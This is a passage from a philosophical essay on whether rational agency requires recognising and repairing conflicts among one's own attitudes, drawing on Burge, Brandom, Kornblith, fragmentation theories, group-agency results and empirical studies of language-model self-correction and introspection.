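On the most demanding reading of the first premise, a rational agent must recognise a conflict among its own attitudes, see it as a reason to change them, and change them for that reason. A model that arrives at the right beliefs without noticing that its old ones conflicted with the evidence is therefore not a rational agent on this reading. Worsnip's account of belief requires less, because a person can be disposed to drop one of two conflicting beliefs without thinking of the conflict as a reason to do so.

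### Reasons that apply to one's own beliefs

The philosopher Tyler Burge calls the ability to assess one's own reasons *critical reasoning*. All reasoning responds to reasons, but a critical reasoner also thinks of them as reasons and can ask whether they are good. In *The Agential Point of View*, Sorgiovanni (2019) defends Burge's argument that this ability requires a special kind of self-knowledge.

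Suppose a juror believes the defendant is guilty. She goes over her grounds and reasonably concludes that they all come from a witness who was in another city at the time of the crime. That conclusion immediately makes it reasonable for her to give up her belief or look for better grounds. Now suppose she is reviewing another juror's belief. She may have good reason to think that he relies on the same witness, when he actually relies on a fingerprint. Her conclusion that he should change his mind would then be reasonable but wrong.

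Burge argues that if we knew our own beliefs only by observing ourselves, we could make the same mistake every time we reviewed them. Even a reasonable review would then not be enough to settle what it was reasonable for us to believe. Critical reasoning does settle this, so we must know some of our attitudes without relying on observation. Burge also thinks that fully understanding reasons requires the concept "I". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* explains that a reason directs a thinker to change or keep an attitude. A system that judged beliefs to be well or badly supported, without taking any of them to be its own, would have no reason to change anything.

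Brie Gertler disputes the step about observation. She compares two jurors who realise that their evidence is weak. One finds that he still believes the defendant is guilty, and has to wear the belief down by repeatedly imagining the defendant's version of events. The other's belief disappears at once. Gertler argues that the jurors differ in how their reasons affect their beliefs, and that the second juror could have learned what she believed by observation. Sorgiovanni replies that the second juror could still have been reasonable while being wrong about what she believed, and that the link Burge requires is therefore missing.

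Gertler's weaker link seems to be enough for the demanding reading, which requires only that an agent revise *because* it recognises a conflict. This makes the requirement easier for a machine to meet. A language model can read its earlier statements in its context window, which is a kind of observation, and it might then withdraw one directly.

Self-knowledge may also be too limited to help an agent recognise its conflicts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Problem with Critical Reasoning* discusses judgements such as "I am now thinking that water is wet", which are true whenever someone thinks them. A person could make many such judgements and still commit simple logical errors, because knowing what one thinks is different from knowing whether one's thoughts are consistent.

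Burge allows that a creature can have a mind without being capable of critical reasoning. He accepts that human infants and many animals have thoughts they cannot reflect on. A system that could not reflect on its thoughts would not be a critical reasoner, but it could still have beliefs and respond to reasons.

### Becoming one agent

In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Christine Korsgaard illustrates her argument about action with a student, Jeremy, who sits down to study, feels restless and goes out for a walk. He passes a bookshop and decides to buy a book, but before he can go in, a friend invites him for a beer. The noise in the bar gives him a headache, so he goes home. He follows a desire at every step but does not study, finish his walk, buy a book or drink a beer.

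Korsgaard holds that an action must come from the whole person. A self-conscious person can step back from any desire and ask whether to act on it. If she simply follows whichever desire is strongest, her movements come from her desires and there is no single agent behind them. She makes herself one agent by choosing on principles she is prepared to apply on later occasions. A conflict among her aims therefore gives her a reason to address it, since otherwise her impulses will determine what she does.

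This resembles Shea's argument about the buffet, but Shea accepts any mechanism that makes goals fit together. A fixed set of weights would have kept Jeremy at his desk without any reflection. Korsgaard can answer that fixed weights would be something that happened to Jeremy, not something he chose. But she also treats animals as agents, because instinct unifies their behaviour, so she requires reflection only of creatures that can question their own desires. She also allows that actions can be defective, and we would certainly blame Jeremy for wasting his afternoon.

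### Answering for what one has said

Robert Brandom locates the duty to repair conflicts in conversation. As Sparrow and Flenady (2025) explain in *The Testimony Gap*, he holds that anyone who asserts something takes on a commitment and becomes responsible for defending it. Someone who says that a wire is made entirely of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made entirely of aluminium. A person can claim that the wire is both, even though this is impossible, but they would be wrong to do so and ought to withdraw one of the claims. Speakers keep score by tracking what each has committed themselves to and what each is still entitled to say.

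*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) uses a similar idea to define a measure of "epistemic stability" for language models. A model that asserts that Paris is the capital of France is also committed to Paris being a city in France. Denying the second claim while maintaining the first would count against the model, even though it never explicitly stated the second.

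Commitments extend to action. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire. She does not grab her favourite toy and run, and has no idea that she should, so she has not really understood what she said.

Brandom's account gives little support to the idea that contradiction ends agency. Someone who has made two incompatible claims has a duty to withdraw one, and only a speaker with real commitments can be in that position. If he refuses to withdraw either claim, he loses his entitlement to both and his listeners will trust him less, but they can still criticize him as a speaker. He would not count as a speaker if he were unable to take on commitments at all.

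Philip Pettit's *The Birth of Ethics* (2018) explains why people value this kind of accountability. It argues that people make themselves reliable to one another by giving up excuses, and that others can then call them to account. Suppose a man says, "I seem to believe that my neighbour is honest." If he later refuses to lend her money, he can say that he misjudged his own mind. If he had said outright that she was honest, he could not use that excuse, though he could still say that he had changed his mind. If he promises to lend her the money, he gives up both excuses. An agent must be able to recognise that it has fallen short of its word to take part in this practice.

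The chatbot that stands by both statements about Barcelona would be no use as a partner in this practice, because nobody could rely on either statement. But Pettit separates rationality from the reasoning that makes someone accountable. In *Rationality, Reasoning and Group Agency* (2007), he allows that an animal can be rational without asking itself whether its attitudes fit together. People can ask this, which gives them a way to improve. Pettit applies the same idea to organisations. Someone alone on an island would have nobody to answer to, but would still have good reason to correct a false belief about which berries were poisonous.

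### Kornblith's objections to reflection

Hilary Kornblith thinks philosophers have greatly overrated reflection. His first objection is that our beliefs about our beliefs are as fallible as any others. A woman might believe that her brother is lying and also believe that she has no good reason to think so. These beliefs conflict, but she may have noticed real signs of lying that she cannot describe, in which case she should give up the belief about her reasons. Kornblith, in *Epistemic Justification and Reflection*, sees no basis for always giving the higher-order belief priority.

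Psychologists have found many cases in which people misjudge their own reasons. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40 per cent of shoppers chose the one on the far right and only 12 per cent the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice. A shopper who reflected on why she preferred her pair would have become more satisfied with a reason that had nothing to do with her choice. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Second Thoughts and the Epistemological Enterprise*, Kornblith calls some reflective processes "cognitive yes-men" because they raise our confidence in what we already believe without making those beliefs more reliable.

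The same objection applies to answering other people's challenges. Kornblith imagines a community that settles disputes by consulting a soothsayer. Its members might be able to answer every challenge their neighbours would think to make and still have terrible grounds for their beliefs.

Kornblith's second objection is a regress, which Tweedt (2015) summarises in a review of *On Reflection*. If beliefs are untrustworthy until we have checked them, then so is the belief we form by checking, which we must check too, and so on without end. This is a serious problem for anyone who requires an agent to review every belief, but much less serious for someone who requires only the *ability* to review beliefs when a conflict comes up. Kornblith acknowledges that most philosophers who tie justified belief to reflection hold a view of this second kind.

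Tweedt worries that Kornblith's *On Reflection* is itself an exercise in reflection. Readers whom it persuades will have improved their beliefs by thinking about how they form them, though the book seems to deny that they can expect this. But Kornblith holds that reflection sometimes helps and sometimes does harm, so he can accept that it helped here. He says he reflects to make his beliefs more likely to be true, and he values reflection only so far as it does that.

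Kornblith's third objection is that animals and small children respond to reasons without reflecting on them. If rationality required reflection, a toddler who believed a ball was under the sofa because she saw it roll there would not have formed that belief rationally.

### A thermostat, a dog and an unnoticed correction

A thermostat set to 20 degrees switches on the heating when the room is at 17. This removes a mismatch between a setting and a room, not between two attitudes. If we gave it two sensors and a circuit that ignores whichever one strays furthest from the last recorded temperature, it would restore agreement among its own states, but it still would not treat the disagreement as a reason. The demanding reading excludes the thermostat, which seems right. But Kornblith can exclude it too, because its fixed response is not sensitive to whether a measurement is good evidence.

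A dog is a harder case for the demanding reading. Suppose a dog follows the scent of a fox across a field and finds a sack that someone has dragged along the ground. It abandons the trail, returns to the gate and tries another direction. The dog changed course because of what it found, and it would have kept going if it had found fresh paw prints. *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?* (Melis and Monsó 2023) distinguishes unreflective from reflective responses to reasons, and argues that animals are clearly capable of the first kind. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (Melis and Blakey 2025) examines the same kind of response in young children.

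The sack is an *undermining defeater* because it removes the dog's reason for thinking that the fox went this way, without showing that the fox is somewhere else. As Niederl and Virányi (2026) note in *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, Melis and Monsó use animals' responses to such defeaters to argue that some animals also respond to reasons reflectively. Experiments suggest that chimpanzees are sensitive to these defeaters. In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (2025), Schleihauf, Engelmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees clues about which of two boxes held food, and sometimes then revealed that a clue was worthless, for example because a stone had made the rattling noise. The chimpanzees took this into account when they chose again. But this may not require thoughts about thoughts, since an animal could represent the stone, the noise and the food without representing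 its own belief that the food was in the box.

People, too, may be able to resolve a conflict between their beliefs without thinking about those beliefs. Some philosophers hold that to infer a conclusion from a premise, a thinker must *take* the premise to support the conclusion. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) argues that a thinker who takes a bad reason to be a good one is still making an inference. It also reports that Paul Boghossian, who defends the taking condition, denies that it requires thoughts about one's own thoughts. Similarly, a woman who sees two signs giving different platforms for the same train might realise that it cannot leave from both, and stop believing one sign, without considering what she believes.

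A man might think that Budapest is the capital of Romania, read several articles about Bucharest, and a month later tell a friend that Bucharest is the capital, with no idea that he ever thought otherwise. This seems a perfectly good revision, and most of our corrections are probably like it. If rationality required him to notice the conflict, very little human belief would count as rational.

The man still has an ability that the dog lacks. If his friend produced an old letter in which he named Budapest, he could say that he had been wrong. He can therefore deal with conflicts that do not go away by themselves, and others can correct him by pointing them out. Brandom and Pettit are right that our dealings with one another depend on this ability, but the dog seems to be a rational agent without it.

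### What people do when they see the conflict

People can recognise their own conflicts, but they do not always use this ability to restore coherence. The economist Maurice Allais devised one of the best-known tests, which offers two choices about a draw with 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, option A pays $1 million whichever ticket comes up. Option B pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. In the second choice, the options are unchanged except that tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option.

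Many people choose A the first time and B the second. This breaks the independence condition, because the two options in each choice differ only on the first eleven tickets, and those tickets pay the same amounts in both choices. If A is better the first time, it should be better the second time.

Slovic and Tversky (1974), in *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?*, gave students this problem and a similar one. Students who had violated independence then read an argument that the last 89 tickets should make no difference, while those who had followed it read a defence of Allais's pattern. All of them could then choose again. Most kept their original choices, and there was no net shift towards independence.

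This could mean that people tolerate incoherence even when they see it, or that the students saw no incoherence because they rejected the independence condition. A student might reasonably think that missing out on a guaranteed million is worse than losing a gamble that would probably have paid nothing anyway. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations because it did not establish whether the students wanted to satisfy independence.

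In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked participants which general rules for making choices, including independence and transitivity, they wanted their own decisions to follow. Payments gave participants a reason to answer honestly. Participants then chose between lotteries. When a participant's choices broke a rule they had endorsed, the researchers pointed out the conflict, and the participant could change the choices, give up the rule, or leave both as they were.

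Most participants wanted to follow the rules, and many who had broken one changed their choices to fit it. By their own standards, the violation was a mistake. They saw a conflict between two of their own attitudes and repaired it, which is close to what the demanding reading describes. Others left the conflict in place, but nobody would conclude that they had no preferences or were not agents. The ability to repair such conflicts is therefore common among people, but people would not meet a condition of agency that required them to use it every time.

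### Whether a language model can take on commitments

Sparrow and Flenady argue that language models cannot answer for what they say. Following Brandom, they hold that asserting is an action for which the speaker is responsible. They argue that machines cannot be responsible for anything and so cannot assert. In their view, holding someone responsible makes sense only if we can imagine that person feeling remorse or suffering punishment, and we have no idea what would count as remorse in something that looks like a filing cabinet. They think the conclusion holds even if machines cannot be responsible for some other reason.

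Sparrow and Flenady compare a model's outputs to the squawks of a parrot trained to say "That is red" in front of red things. The parrot may reliably indicate that something is red, but it does not know that red things are coloured or that they are not green. Sparrow and Flenady grant that ChatGPT can sometimes state such connections. But ChatGPT cannot stop at a red light or take the blame for failing to, and they doubt that it can have the concept of red without being able to do these things. They conclude that a human being must vouch for a model's output before anyone can use it as a reason.

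Part of this comparison is out of date, because a programming agent that reports a failing test and then rewrites the code does act on its report. The point about blame still holds, but it has nothing to do with coherence. Sparrow and Flenady would say that even a perfectly consistent model asserts nothing. On their view, the model in the Barcelona case never made a claim, so it has not contradicted itself. Its failure to repair the conflict therefore cannot be what shows that it is not a rational agent.

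In *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, Sambrotta (2026) develops a related argument from that paper. The argument centres on the distinction between following a rule and merely behaving in line with one. Children learn to speak from people who treat their remarks as right or wrong and expect them to answer for what they say. Models learn which words tend to follow others, and further training with human feedback only adjusts these patterns. *LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* accepts that chatbots offer reasons, respond to challenges and take back claims when asked, but treats this as a simulation of assertion. Sambrotta agrees, and rejects the suggestions that a chatbot asserts things on its maker's behalf or in the partial way a young child does.

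How a model is trained does not show that it only simulates speech. A child's learning also consists of physical changes in a brain, and we do not conclude that the child only simulates speech. If correction by others can turn a child's babble into assertion, we need some further reason to think that correction by human raters could never do the same for a model's output. In *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, Marchettoni (2025) uses Brandom's own theory to argue that an AI system can be a participant if it can play the game of giving and asking for reasons, however complex its network.

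Accountability is a better reason to require that an agent recognise and repair its own conflicts. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that keeping score requires a practice in which each side assesses the other and is accountable. Tanner Leighton takes a middle position, holding that models are highly sensitive to the norms of language but entirely lack the capacity to own commitments. A user can get a chatbot to withdraw a claim in one conversation and find it repeating the claim in the next. A person who did this would not have taken the withdrawal seriously.

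In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad (2026) applied Brandom's standard to one answer from Claude Sonnet on whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. Muhammad treated the answer as a set of commitments, then pressed the model to restate its position in morally loaded terms and asked it to suppose that a study had contradicted one of its optimistic premises. The model stayed coherent and could discuss revising its position, but it did not clearly acknowledge which claims it was withdrawing. One answer is very little evidence, and people also change their position in arguments without admitting it.

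### Whether models correct themselves

Researchers have more often tested whether models can find and fix their own errors. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models solve a problem, look for faults in their answer, and then improve it, without being told whether the first answer was right. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round of revision and to 89.0 after two. Earlier studies had reported improvements, but some of them had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5 per cent. The model could often fix a wrong answer, but it was poor at identifying which answers were wrong.

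Reasoning models changed this. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers and adherence to a required format. Its accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent during training. It also began to stop partway through a solution and re-examine its earlier steps, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, found similar re-examination in the model before reinforcement learning, and found that R1-Zero's answers were no more accurate when they included it. That may be because harder problems prompt more re-examination.

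Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) tested whether models correct other people's mistakes more often than their own, by placing the same mistake either in the user's message or in the model's unfinished answer. The fourteen models in the main comparison corrected the mistake far less often when it was in their own answer, with an average shortfall of 64.5 per cent. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake removed most of the difference. Tsui suggests that these models learned from polished human answers, which rarely contain a mistake followed by a correction, whereas reasoning models practise recovering from their mistakes during reinforcement learning.

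The effect of "Wait" shows that a model can fail to repair an error that it is able to repair. It is less clear that the model recognises its error as a reason to make the correction, since the word makes a correction a likely continuation of the text, and a model might produce one for that reason alone. But making the right correction requires the model to identify what was wrong. Doing so shows at least the kind of sensitivity to reasons that the dog shows, and *AGM-Bench*'s results for 2026 suggest that reasoning models still have difficulty sustaining it over a series of revisions.

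### Whether models can report their own states

Burge's critical reasoner also knows its own attitudes without observing them. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, looked for something similar in 21 open models. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical, and compared its answers with the probabilities it gave to the sentences. If a model had special access to its own states, its answers should have matched its own probabilities better than they matched a similar model's, but they did not.

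In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found some evidence of such access in larger models. Lindsey recorded the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, added it to a model's activity during an unrelated conversation, and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. It almost never reported an injected thought when there was none, so it was not simply guessing.

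Lindsey also tested whether a model can tell which statements are its own. He inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say it. The model usually answered that the word was an accident. But when he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's activity before that point, it more often accepted the word as intended, and sometimes made up a reason for it. The model seems to check its earlier internal states as well as the text when deciding whether to accept a word as its own. This is a limited and unreliable form of what Burge has in mind, and the invented reasons resemble those of the shoppers who praised their stockings. This ability would not be enough to resolve the Barcelona case, because a model could correctly recognise both statements as its own and still fail to see that they conflict.

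## Whose consistency counts: one system's parts, copies and moments

Two contradictory statements count against an agent's rationality only if that agent made both. If Ann says the chemist is open and her brother says it is shut, one of them is wrong, but neither is irrational. If Ann says both, she is inconsistent. We rarely need to check whether the same person made both statements, because a human body normally has one mind for life. It is harder to tell whether a single agent made both when a system holds thousands of conversations at once and engineers can copy, pause and restart it.

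### Beliefs in separate fragments

Even one person's beliefs may not form a single body. David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators*, gives an example from his own life. He used to believe three things about Princeton:

- Nassau Street runs roughly east-west.
- The railway nearby runs roughly north-south.
- The street and the railway are roughly parallel.

By "roughly" he meant within 20 degrees. If the street is at most 20 degrees off east-west and the railway at most 20 degrees off north-south, the angle between them is at least 50 degrees, so the three beliefs cannot all be true.

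Lewis's explanation is that his beliefs lay in overlapping fragments, which guided him in different situations. One fragment contained the belief about the street, another contained the belief about the railway, and both contained the belief that the two were parallel. Each fragment was consistent. No fragment contained all three beliefs, so Lewis denies that he ever believed their conjunction. When he finally put them together, he changed his mind at once, and concluded that the street and the railway both run northeast-southwest. (Davidson divided the mind for a similar purpose, to explain how a man can deceive himself.)

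Egan (2021), in *Fragmented Models of Belief*, imagines how such a man would behave. When asked on Nassau Street which way is north, he points across the street. When asked on the train, he points along the tracks. To get from the street to the tracks, or back, he sets off at right angles to the one he is leaving, as if the two were parallel. No single map of Princeton predicts all of this behaviour, so if we insisted on one map, we would have to deny that some of it came from his beliefs.

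Robert Stalnaker suggested in 1984, in a passage quoted in *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, that a person can be in two stable belief states at the same time, each of which explains what the person does in a different kind of situation. In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) represent this idea as a table in which each row names a situation and lists the information that the person can use in it. For example, Jack's neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone mentions her name, he can say at once where she lives, but if someone asks who lives in 23-H, he cannot answer.

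Such a table can also describe a conflict. Suppose a witness to a crime picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups but produces a fat, beardless face when she works with a police artist, and is confident both times. To predict what she will do, we need to know which belief goes with which task. Saying only that she believes both that the man had a beard and that he did not isn't enough, because that would apply equally well to a second witness who picks beardless men and draws bearded ones.

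A table for the Barcelona model would list Madrid as the capital of Spain in the row for plain geography questions, and Barcelona in the row for conversations about friendship. This could explain how the model came to make both statements, but not why it replied that both stand after the user had put them side by side, because on Lewis's account no fragment contains both.

### Whether fragmentation is an excuse

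Stalnaker suggested that all of a person's actions can be rational if a coherent picture of the world guides each of them, even if no single picture guides them all. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, make this precise with the rule that a person should choose the act with the highest expected utility according to the probabilities that guide them in that situation. By this rule, Lewis acts rationally when he points along the tracks, although his beliefs as a whole are inconsistent.

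Lewis's action is excusable under the rule, but his state of mind is not. Elga and Rayo hold that rationality often requires people to think in ways that unify their beliefs, and they apply the same rule to decisions about what to think about next. Suppose that comparing his two maps would take Lewis a minute and has a 30 per cent chance of sparing him a ten-minute detour. The expected saving is three minutes, which is more than the minute it takes, so he ought to compare them. But the 30 per cent has to come from the row that applies at the time, and if that row makes him certain which way the railway runs, he has no reason under the rule to check.

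Fragmentation can also be an advantage. Egan argues that people who form some beliefs unreliably may do well to keep them apart from the rest, so that errors don't spread by inference. If there is strong evidence that a mushroom is poisonous, a man who believes this in the woods but has no opinion at the dinner table responds to the evidence better than a man who is convinced everywhere that the mushroom is safe. Keeping beliefs apart also saves effort, since a driver in Baltimore has no use for beliefs about the streets of New Brunswick.

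*Fragmentation and the preface paradox* argues that we can keep a structural requirement of consistency without assuming that a person's beliefs form one unified body. Pillin argues in a dissertation that justification is fragmented too. If so, two conflicting beliefs might each be justified in the context where the person uses it. But neither view makes the beliefs consistent, or helps someone who brings both to the same question.

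In *Against fragmentation*, Norby doubts that talk of fragments explains anything. If a fragment is "active" just when a person acts as if its contents were true, then the theory predicts only that people act on a belief when they act on it. It can add at most that believers act on the belief in *some* situations, but people who merely go along with a claim also act on it in some situations. If you complain that the man with the gold tooth stole your hat, I may call him that too, to keep the conversation moving, although I know the tooth is not gold. The Barcelona model may have been going along with its user in the same way, in which case it had no second belief to conflict with the first.

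Norby's objection is fair when someone invents a new fragment for every contradiction. Elga and Rayo reply that the rows of a good table must be broad enough to give a systematic description. If friendly conversation led a model to misname the capitals of Spain, Brazil and Australia, a table with two rows would predict its answers about Canada's capital. If the model had made only the mistake about Barcelona, the table would only restate that mistake.

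A rival explanation is that people miss conflicts because of how they process representations. Stalnaker imagined a machine that receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. The machine then has enough information to tell whether the sum is odd, but it cannot do so until someone adds a third component to combine the two results. Stalnaker took the example to support fragmentation, but *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* argues that the machine's limits come from how it processes its representations and need not involve a divided state of belief.

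One reason to prefer this explanation is that dividing an agent's beliefs into coherent fragments still attributes too much knowledge to it. Suppose a student can see in one sitting that a first formula implies a second, and that the second implies a third. A perfectly coherent fragment that contained both facts would also contain the fact that the first implies the third, which the student may be unable to see. If the explanation is right, a model may leave a contradiction unresolved because it never compares the two statements, and we need not suppose that its beliefs are divided into fragments.

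### Groups that contradict themselves

Several minds may also make up one agent. *Individual Rationality Needn't Generalize to Rational Consensus* describes three judges who must decide by majority whether a defendant broke a contract. The defendant is liable if the contract forbade a certain act (*p*) and the defendant did it (*q*). The judges might vote as follows.

| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
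|---|---|---|---|
| First judge | yes | yes | yes |
| Second judge | yes | no | no |
| Third judge | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent, but the court accepts *p*, accepts *q*, and denies that both are true. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. The circular ranking that Betz and Richardson derived from three consistent authors has the same cause. The problem also arises with "or". In an example from Philip Pettit's *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), an appellant should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. A majority rejects each ground, but two of the three judges favour a retrial.

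Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that a different way of counting votes would not solve the problem. Suppose the court must take a consistent view on every question, whatever consistent views the judges hold. Suppose also that all votes count equally and that the same rule applies to every proposition. Two votes out of three are then either enough for the court to accept a proposition or not enough. If they are enough, the court contradicts itself by accepting *p*, *q* and "not both". If they are not enough, it contradicts itself by accepting not-*p*, not-*q* and "both", since it must take a view on every question.

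The court can avoid the inconsistency by not using the same rule to decide every proposition. It might vote only on *p* and *q*, for example, and deduce the verdict from the results. The defendant is then liable, although two of the three judges think otherwise.

In *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit build an account of agency on this result. An agent needs beliefs and goals that fit together well enough to act on. A group that always accepted the majority view on each question would sometimes fail to meet this requirement, so to be an agent it must sometimes overrule most of its members. It can do this through coherent self-revision, for example by holding a provisional vote, comparing the result with its earlier decisions, and, if they conflict, deciding together which to reverse. As *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* explains, List and Pettit think that groups which preserve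 their rationality in this way also bear responsibility as agents.

Critics reply that the members' tactics may explain a group's consistency. If the second judge knows that the court will deduce its verdict from the votes on *p* and *q*, she can vote against *p* even though she accepts it. Then *p* gets only one vote, and the court reaches the verdict she thinks is right. The court's record is consistent, but only because one judge misreported her opinion.

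List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) compares groups to artificial systems, since both can be goal-directed agents that are not human. The dilemma can also arise in a system made of several models. Suppose three copies of a model vote on whether a borrower's income is high enough, whether her debts are low enough, and whether to approve the loan, which requires both. Their majorities can conflict just as the judges' did. A program that deduces the decision from the first two votes makes the whole system consistent, even if two of the three copies would have refused the loan and neither has changed its view. If the agent is the whole system, the copies' disagreement is a stage in its deliberation rather than a contradiction.

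### Commitment to unity

Carol Rovane, in *The Bounds of Agency* (1998), argues that an agent is whatever is committed to overall rational unity, which means resolving contradictions among its beliefs, ranking its preferences, and acting on a judgement that takes all of them into account. On this view, an agent need not coincide with a human body. Colleagues who run a laboratory together may deliberate from a single point of view and so form one agent, though merely counting the votes of three judges does not make them one. One human being may also contain several agents with separate projects.

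On this view, a commitment to unity makes something an agent, whether or not it achieves that unity, so an inconsistent agent is still an agent. But a system that saw its two statements conflict, and did not treat the conflict as its own to resolve, would not be one agent with respect to both. Of the accounts so far, this one comes close to supporting the claim that a system without coherent self-revision is not an agent. However, it implies only that the two statements do not come from a single agent. The model's ordinary answers about geography may still come from something committed to keeping them consistent.

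A politician who promises farmers high grain prices and bakers low ones might try to avoid criticism by saying that two agents made the promises. But if he hopes to win one office with both groups' votes, his project depends on both promises and commits him to reconciling them.

### Plans over a lifetime

Michael Bratman explains how plans unify an agent over time. As Millgram (2013) explains in *Segmented Agency*, a plan in Bratman's sense is stable, which means that someone who has adopted it needs a special reason to reconsider it. A policy is a plan for a class of cases, and some policies concern what to count as a reason. For instance, a woman may have decided long ago that salary will never determine where she works. Bratman thinks such policies help make her the same person over the years, and that a desire is fully her own when she has a policy of treating it as a reason.

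Millgram denies that a whole life needs this kind of unity. People master a job or social role, along with its standards, and then often have to leave it for another. Their policies suit the role and cannot cover unforeseen changes. Millgram imagines a Jewish professor in 1930s Germany whose policies include taking his old supervisor's advice, ignoring outlandish rumours and keeping politics out of career decisions. The supervisor tells him not to take events so seriously. The professor would do well to drop all three policies and leave the country, although none of his other policies requires it. Bratman's account does not explain how this could be fully the professor's own decision, yet it seems a clear case of someone thinking for himself.

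Millgram concludes that human agency comes in segments. Each segment typically has its own policies, and no policy connects one segment to the next. A banker who thought money worthless when he was a monk has not contradicted himself, even if the monk would have rejected all the banker's reasons for changing. But the segments belong to one person, so the banker still owes any debts he ran up as a monk.

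Millgram also questions whether people's policies fit together at any one time. Children copy theirs from parents, friends and television, and nothing ensures that these sources agree. Some Romantic writers feared that a person without inner conflict would never mature.

### What a person owes to an earlier self

In 2015, Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss both defended the *time-slice* view of rationality, on which what it is rational for a person to believe or do at a given time depends only on the person's mental states at that time. Hedden adds that people should treat their own past opinions like those of others. If Ann remembers thinking yesterday that a bridge was safe, this is some evidence that it is, as a friend's opinion would be, but she has no extra reason to keep the opinion just because it was hers.

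One argument for this view is that we should not have to solve puzzles about personal identity to judge what someone ought to believe. If a machine scanned a woman, destroyed her and built an exact replica on Mars, philosophers would disagree about whether the replica was the same person. It would be odd if the replica's beliefs were rational or irrational depending on who was right.

John Broome defends a requirement that conflicts with the time-slice view. If someone intends to do something, and nothing cancels the intention, they must later either still intend it or be considering whether to do it. Heinzelmann, in *Rationality is not coherence*, discusses a dieter who decides at lunchtime to skip dessert that evening. Suppose he has forgotten this by dinner and orders a tart without considering whether to skip dessert. For Broome, the main events that cancel an intention are considering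 the question again, coming to believe that the thing is done, and realising that it is impossible. Forgetting does not cancel it, so the dieter is irrational by this requirement. He is not irrational on the time-slice view, because nothing in his mind at dinner conflicts with ordering the tart.

The time-slice verdict seems better here. The dieter's memory has failed, but he has not ignored any reason he was aware of. Broome could accept this by adding forgetting to the list.

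Hedden and Moss have more difficulty with changes of mind that don't involve forgetting. Suppose a climber has no preference between two paths up a mountain. She takes the left one, turns back after an hour to take the right one, then turns back again, and by dark she has not reached the top. Bratman can say that she failed to treat her decision as settled. But Hedden can say that she made a mistake each time she turned, because by then the path she was on was the quicker way up. Similarly, the betting argument over time turned out to expose a conflict between a plan and credences that Ann held on the same night. It is less clear that anything has gone wrong when changing course has no downside.

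Saved copies are a better test, since they completely separate an agent's past from its memory. Suppose an AI system buys parts for a company. At two o'clock it learns that a supplier has gone bankrupt and forms an intention to buy elsewhere. At three it crashes. Engineers restart it from a copy they saved at noon, and it places an order with the bankrupt supplier. The restarted system has broken Broome's requirement only if it is the same agent, because then it has lost an intention without any cancelling event. But the fault lies with the backup in either case. The time-slice view gives this answer without settling which agent it is, because the restarted system acts sensibly on the information it has.

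The view is less helpful when copies run side by side. Suppose the engineers start the noon copy while the original is still running, and one believes the supplier is bankrupt while the other believes it is solvent. We can't tell whether these beliefs conflict within one agent unless we already know which states belong to that agent. It is natural to count two agents here, since neither copy can use the other's information. Each can treat the other's opinion as evidence from a thinker with the same training, much as Hedden thinks people should treat their own past opinions.

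If Hedden and Moss are right, rationality requires an agent's attitudes to fit together at each moment, but it does not require the agent to revise them so that they fit. The first premise of the argument against incoherent systems would then be false as stated. A system that could not revise anything would meet every requirement if engineers kept replacing its conflicting states with coherent ones. This is hard to accept, because reasoning takes time. On the time-slice view, we can assess a thinker's state before and after reasoning, but it is hard to explain the difference between someone who works out a conclusion and someone who acquires the same belief from a blow to the head.

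### Weights, conversations and characters

One candidate for the agent in a language model is the set of weights, which every conversation shares. If the weights are the agent, its consistency depends on what it says across all conversations. Llama 2 then contradicts itself in its two answers about the albatross, as does GPT-4o in its different answers about whether a person who never trained knows how to sing. But by the same standard, a model also contradicts itself when it writes one speech for an astronomer and another for a believer in a flat Earth, even though writing speeches for people who disagree is not irrational.

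Another candidate for the agent is a single conversation. On this view, only statements within the same conversation have to be consistent, and opposite answers in separate chats are a disagreement between two agents with the same origin and training. Consistency is easy to achieve in a short conversation because it contains few statements that could conflict. If a separate memory carries text from one conversation to the next, the agent extends across both.

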